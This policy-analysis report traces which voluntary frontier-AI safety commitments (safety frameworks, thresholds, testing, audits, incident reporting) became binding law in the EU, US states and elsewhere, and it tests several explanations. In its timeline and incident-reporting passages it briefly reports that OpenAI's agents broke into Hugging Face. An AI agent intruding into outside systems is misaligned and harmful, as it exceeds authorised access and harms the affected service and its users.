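In other fields, voluntary rules became binding most easily when they were precise and cheap to follow and an institution already had the power to impose them. The AI commitments can be compared more closely because companies and governments made them within seven months, in a handful of documents, and the same legislatures then adopted some but not others.

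The table shows what happened to eight commitments. "Kept" means that a law or code requires at least as much as the commitment, and "weakened" means that it requires less. "Exceeded" means that lawmakers made a kept commitment much more demanding. The ratings are based on how closely the law or code matches the commitment, whether or not it came from the summit.

| Commitment | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea | Britain and US federal |
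|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Kept (Code) | Kept (statute) | Kept (statute) | Kept (statute) | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Companies' own thresholds** | Kept (Code) | Weakened (statute) | Weakened (statute) | Weakened (statute) | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Governments' shared thresholds** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **No-deployment promise** | Kept (Code) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
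| **Self-testing** | Kept (statute) | Kept (statute) | Kept (statute) | Kept (statute) | Kept (statute) | Nothing |
| **Outside audit** | Weakened (Code) | Weakened (statute) | Weakened (statute) | Exceeded (statute) | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Government access to models** | Kept after release (statute) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Weakened (mandate) | Weakened (mandate) |
| **Incident reporting** | Exceeded (statute) | Exceeded (statute) | Exceeded (statute) | Exceeded (statute) | Kept (statute) | Nothing |

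Some of these entries overstate how much is binding. South Korea's duties covered no model when they took effect, the entries marked "Code" apply only to companies that sign it, and Illinois's framework and audit duties start only in 2028. The baseline for audits is also very low, because companies had promised only to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking them. California and New York require part of that explanation from large developers, who must disclose how far outsiders helped assess a model's risks but not whether outsiders check that they follow their frameworks. The EU's Code also deals mainly with outside testing of models.

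Two rows are hard to explain. The no-deployment promise had the firmest wording of any summit commitment, and some companies already had it in their policies, but no American state requires it. Governments barely mentioned incidents at Seoul, yet the EU and three states now make companies report them.

### Company practice

The simplest explanation is that lawmakers turned existing practice into law. They know that companies can do what they already do. A company that already does what a law would require has little reason to fight it, and may want its rivals held to the same requirement. If this is right, the most widely practised commitments should have survived best.

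Commitments seem more likely to become law when companies already follow them. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks before California's law took effect, and the legislature cited the practice in its findings. CSIS also points to a 2025 University of Oxford study that compared companies' published frameworks with the EU's Code and found a good deal of agreement. Shared thresholds, which no company was using, did not become law.

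But companies were better at publishing frameworks than at managing risk, so if legislators copied existing practice, they mostly copied the publishing. CSIS reports that Project Midas graded Anthropic B– on the Seoul commitments and other leading developers C or worse. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the best company 34%.

Three rows count against this explanation. Five developers have agreed to let the American institute test their models, but Congress has not required such access. Companies had also practised restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the no-deployment promise but points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do it. Finally, California's legislators described frameworks as established industry practice but did not say this about incident reports.

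### Precise wording

Legislators can copy the wording of a precise commitment into a bill, and the public can see when a company breaks it. This suggests that precise commitments will survive and vague ones will disappear.

Firm, specific wording is a poor predictor of which commitments became law. The framework promise fits the pattern, since it had a deadline and a list of contents and it survived. But companies also "commit not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot contain, and only the EU's Code has anything like that promise. Governments agreed only that they "may" monitor incidents together, yet legislators turned this into reporting deadlines of hours and days.

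Vagueness alone does not keep a commitment out of law. The no-deployment promise is clear about what a company must do but vague about when, because a note at the end of the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, lets a company define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards, the setting in which people use it, or other factors. Companies' own thresholds are just as vague, and they reached all three American statutes, though in weaker form.

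In other fields, the precise duties that survived were mostly cheap too, so it was hard to tell whether precision or low cost mattered. The two can be separated in the AI commitments. Withholding a finished model is a precise duty but a very expensive one, while reporting rare incidents is cheap, and legislators could add the precision that the reporting commitment lacked.

### Who keeps the decision

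Another explanation concerns power. It has three premises:

1. Large developers have more influence over a frontier AI bill than anyone else outside government.
2. They will accept a duty to write something down more readily than a rule that lets someone else decide.
3. A governor can veto a bill or demand changes, so a bill that developers strongly oppose may fail even after the legislature passes it.

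Duties should then survive if they leave the important decisions with the company and fail if they move those decisions elsewhere. This matches the survival of frameworks, companies' own thresholds and self-testing, and the failure of shared thresholds and, outside the EU, government access.

This also explains what happened to the no-deployment promise. Under the Seoul commitments, each company would judge its own model against its own threshold. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned deployment when the risk was unreasonable and let a court judge whether it was. Neither ban became law. The promise survived in the EU's Code, which leaves the judgement to the company. California and New York will also enforce the promise if a company puts it in its own framework. So the states rejected letting a court overrule the company's judgement, which the Seoul promise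 had never included.

New York's original act required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, according to Cooley, while the amended act requires them only to describe how they handle internal governance. CSIS suspects that policymakers are reluctant to make individual executives accountable by law.

How much discretion a commitment leaves companies explains more of the outcomes in the table than company practice or precise wording does, but it doesn't explain why some duties that limit discretion still became law. The Illinois audit is a clear exception, because an outsider will decide whether the company did what it promised. The EU's power to evaluate and recall models is another. Incident reporting is a partial exception, because the state defines an incident but the company first decides whether an event meets the definition.

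### Borrowed law and the whistleblower control

Legislators often borrow from older laws because a clause that courts and agencies already know is quicker to draft and easier to defend than a new one. Commitments with a counterpart in older laws should therefore survive even if the original pledge was vague.

Incident reporting is the best example. Its deadlines resemble those in cybersecurity and product-safety law, in most cases too closely to be a coincidence.

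California enacted whistleblower protection in SB 53 even though neither companies nor governments had promised it at Bletchley or Seoul, which suggests that summit promises don't determine which duties become law. Under SB 53, developers may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the act, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, as Cooley explains. Illinois added protections by amending its Whistleblower Act, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. In the EU, an older directive on whistleblowers covers the AI Act.

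Whistleblower protection also counts against the explanation based on companies' power, because it helps employees take concerns about their employer to a higher authority. It fits the explanation based on borrowed law, and CSIS calls it a low-cost measure.

New York's RAISE Act complicates this explanation. An earlier text protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but the final act has no such section. (Cooley says the 2026 amendment removed it, but Cooley gives the wrong date for the removal of the audit duty, so the timing is uncertain.) New York's general labour law already protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health or safety, so legislators may have thought a special section unnecessary. If so, existing law helped get whistleblower protection included in the Illinois act but led New York to leave it out. Since the explanation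 can account for both outcomes, neither is strong evidence for it.

A second control is registration. Under New York's amended act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement naming its owners and contacts and pays a fee towards the regulator's costs. Illinois also requires disclosure statements and fees. No summit text mentions such a requirement, but it is routine for the banks and insurers that New York's Department of Financial Services already supervises.

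Expensive duties have legal models too. Regulators approve medicines before companies can sell them, inspectors enter food factories, and accountants audit public companies. Legislators could have borrowed from any of these, but most of the equivalent duties for AI failed. A familiar legal model seems to make a duty easier to enact once legislators want it and developers will tolerate it, but it doesn't explain why legislators want it.

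### Incidents and the order of events

A disaster can create demand for a rule, as Chernobyl did, but it cannot explain a law that came first. The order of events in 2026 rules out most of the possible links:

- **27 March:** New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act. The EU and California already have their laws.
- **April:** Anthropic announces Mythos and its hacking abilities.
- **29 May:** LegiScan lists the Illinois bill as enrolled, meaning that both chambers have passed a final text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates enrolment and delivery to the governor to 26 June.
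- **6 July:** The governor of Illinois signs.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face attack therefore explains none of the four laws. Mythos could have influenced only the Illinois law, whose first main draft appeared a month after the Mythos announcement. But at the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, each of which governments had made safer without banning it (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). His argument seems to draw more on older law than on a recent emergency.

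CSIS thinks the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 probably led New York legislators to cover distilled models, but the final act does not include that provision.

Incidents changed the federal debate. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift after Mythos among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process by which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", but the order that followed was voluntary.

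Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill took its core from the Great American AI Act, a longer draft they had published on 4 June. The attack may have helped the bill along, but its sponsors had written most of the substance beforehand.

### The same people in every process

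According to CSIS, the frameworks resemble one another because they evolved together. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so the same ones advised every government. State legislators coordinated their bills, and many of the same campaign groups took part in Europe and America, some with money from the same donors. CSIS prefers this account to the "Brussels effect", the idea that the EU exports its rules through the size of its market.

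Some of the same people worked on AI policy in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for California's SB 1047 and began chairing a working group on the EU's Code of Practice soon after the bill was vetoed. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was vice-chair of another working group on the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI for California's governor.

If the same experts shape pledges and laws, that would explain why the texts look alike, but not why only some of the measures these experts favour become law. Bengio supported SB 1047, which failed, and outside testing in the Code, which survived. The California report offers a better comparison because its proposals on outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection had the same authors and went to the same legislature in the same year. SB 53 made incident reporting and whistleblower protection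 compulsory, but it only requires companies to disclose what outside evaluation they did.

The argument better explains similarities between jurisdictions. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which bills in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards SB 53 once California had settled on a text. A duty missing from SB 53 was then harder to add elsewhere, although Illinois copied most of the California text and still added audits.

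Co-evolution also makes it harder to credit the summits for later laws. If the same people put the same ideas into a pledge and then into a law, the law might have looked the same without the pledge.

### The selection objection

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) identified a problem that affects every row of the table. The paper was a response to scholars who saw that countries mostly obey treaties, even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little.

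Their reply compares treaties to school orchestras. One school district cuts rehearsals by 75% and another makes no cuts. A sceptical school board member attends concerts in both, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Countries, too, may choose to sign treaties that require little.

Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. They cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was shallower than commonly thought, because most emissions cuts came before countries ratified it.

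They also use a model to show why deeper commitments require stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more each can gain by cheating, so the longer the other must threaten to retaliate. In their example, threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

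Their argument is about treaties, but a similar one applies to summit commitments. Legislators and developers may have allowed into law the promises that required the least change. California's duty to publish a framework looks shallow by this standard. In May 2026, all the models above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data came from xAI and OpenAI, which had both published frameworks before the law took effect. Other developers have probably exceeded that threshold without disclosing it. For xAI and OpenAI, the real changes were the penalties for breaking their own frameworks and the deadline for explaining revisions.

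Incident reporting may demand less of developers than its place in the table suggests. California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify as a reportable incident, although hundreds of agents took part. A duty that mostly applies after someone has been hurt requires very little of a developer in an ordinary year. This largely explains how such a vague summit phrase spread so widely, since legislators could agree on reporting partly because they had defined incidents so narrowly.

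The no-deployment promise also costs companies nothing in most years. But when it applies, the company loses a product it may have spent billions developing, whereas an incident report takes a few hours of a lawyer's time. Low cost and a familiar legal model together explain both hard cases better than company practice or precise wording does.

Testing whether cheaper duties are more likely to survive would require estimates of each duty's cost from before the negotiations. Calling a duty cheap because companies accepted it would be circular. Industry objections aren't a reliable measure of cost either, since lobbyists also oppose inexpensive rules. For example, the trade association NetChoice attacked audits in a federal proposal as a threat to trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is evidence that companies dislike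 audits, but not of what an audit would cost.

### Whether modest rules grow

The main reply to Downs and colleagues is that a modest rule can be a first step. Illinois legislators added an annual audit to California's text eight months after SB 53 became law. California's own legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

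Even the idea of stopping a dangerous model has returned, though so far only in a bill. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let a federal official suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group.

Downs and colleagues agree that rules can deepen, but in their best examples, world trade and European integration, governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block retaliation, and governments authorised it only once. Under the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

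The American AI laws show something similar on a small scale. When New York dropped its release ban, it also cut its maximum fines by 90%. Illinois demanded more than California and set a higher maximum fine for repeat violations. Two states are too few to establish a rule, and Illinois may have copied New York's fines. But stronger penalties and inspection powers, as well as longer lists of duties, would suggest that modest AI laws are becoming demanding ones. Laws can also be weakened early, as when legislators cut back the EU's due diligence directive before it applied to anyone.

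### Soft law as a rival

So far, the worst outcome for a commitment has been neglect. Governments can also use voluntary rules to hold back binding ones. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue that scholars had mostly treated the two as alternatives or complements and had overlooked how often governments used one against the other.

One of their examples is a dispute over medicines in the late 1990s, when the United States and its drug companies pressed South Africa over a law that made cheaper imported drugs available. They argued that the law violated trade rules on patents. Developing countries and campaigners won support at the World Health Organization for a non-binding strategy that put public health first, and South African officials cited it in their defence. The American government eased its pressure, and the companies later dropped their lawsuit.

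Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to support each other when powerful states agree, and to conflict when those states disagree. They think the most common conflict occurs when governments use new soft law against existing hard law, because a government can usually find more allies for a nonbinding text.

Their theory is about relations between countries, so it applies only loosely to AI, where the contest is mostly between Washington, the American states and the companies. Still, the pattern has changed as they would expect. In 2023 and 2024, governments with broadly similar aims collected pledges that legislators could later build on. By 2026, the US federal government was promoting voluntary arrangements while trying to stop the states from passing laws.

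The Great American AI Act paired a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year ban on state laws about AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also contained binding duties, and Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the ban would make it do more harm than good. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

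Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would let a voluntary agreement substitute for a state duty. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would count as complying with one of the bill's duties if it made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency or agreed to follow requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article on codes of practice.

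This evidence doesn't prove that companies made their summit promises in order to weaken later laws. A pledge has no legal power over a statute, and only a federal law or a court can override California's. But opponents of a law can cite a pledge to argue that the law is unnecessary. This may help explain why government access has stayed voluntary in Britain, where ministers fear that legislation would damage an arrangement that works. The same explanation doesn't fit the safety framework, which was also a working voluntary practice when California made it compulsory.

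### How few cases there are

The table has 48 cells but far fewer independent cases. The three American acts largely share one text, and if CSIS is right that the EU and California rules co-evolved, those two cases were not fully independent either. The rows also overlap, since a framework contains thresholds and tests, and a no-deployment promise depends on a threshold. That leaves perhaps three separate decisions to enact binding rules, in the EU, California and South Korea, and decisions in London and Washington not to.

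Eight commitments are too few to test six explanations. If each explanation either applies to a commitment or doesn't, there are 64 possible combinations, and eight commitments can illustrate at most eight of them. Several explanations also tend to apply to the same commitments. For example, the duties that cost little to meet are mostly the ones that leave decisions with the company, so the table cannot show whether low cost or company discretion matters more.

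Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, had the same difficulty when comparing six ways of governing AI. The arrangements for the most capable systems also tended to have the weakest institutions, and Rost could not separate the two factors. He concludes that six cases "support pattern identification, not causal inference", a limit that also applies to this report.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who knows that incident reporting spread will look harder for older laws that resemble it. Independent scorers who did not know the outcomes would be more reliable, but it would be hard to find any who understood the subject.

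Pending bills offer a fairer test. According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 requires outside evaluations but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. California and New York did the reverse. If cost and borrowed law matter as much as they seem to, Michigan's legislators will probably drop the evaluation requirement and make incident reports compulsory before they pass the bill. Massachusetts's S. 2630 would be much weaker evidence because it already follows California's SB 53 on both points.
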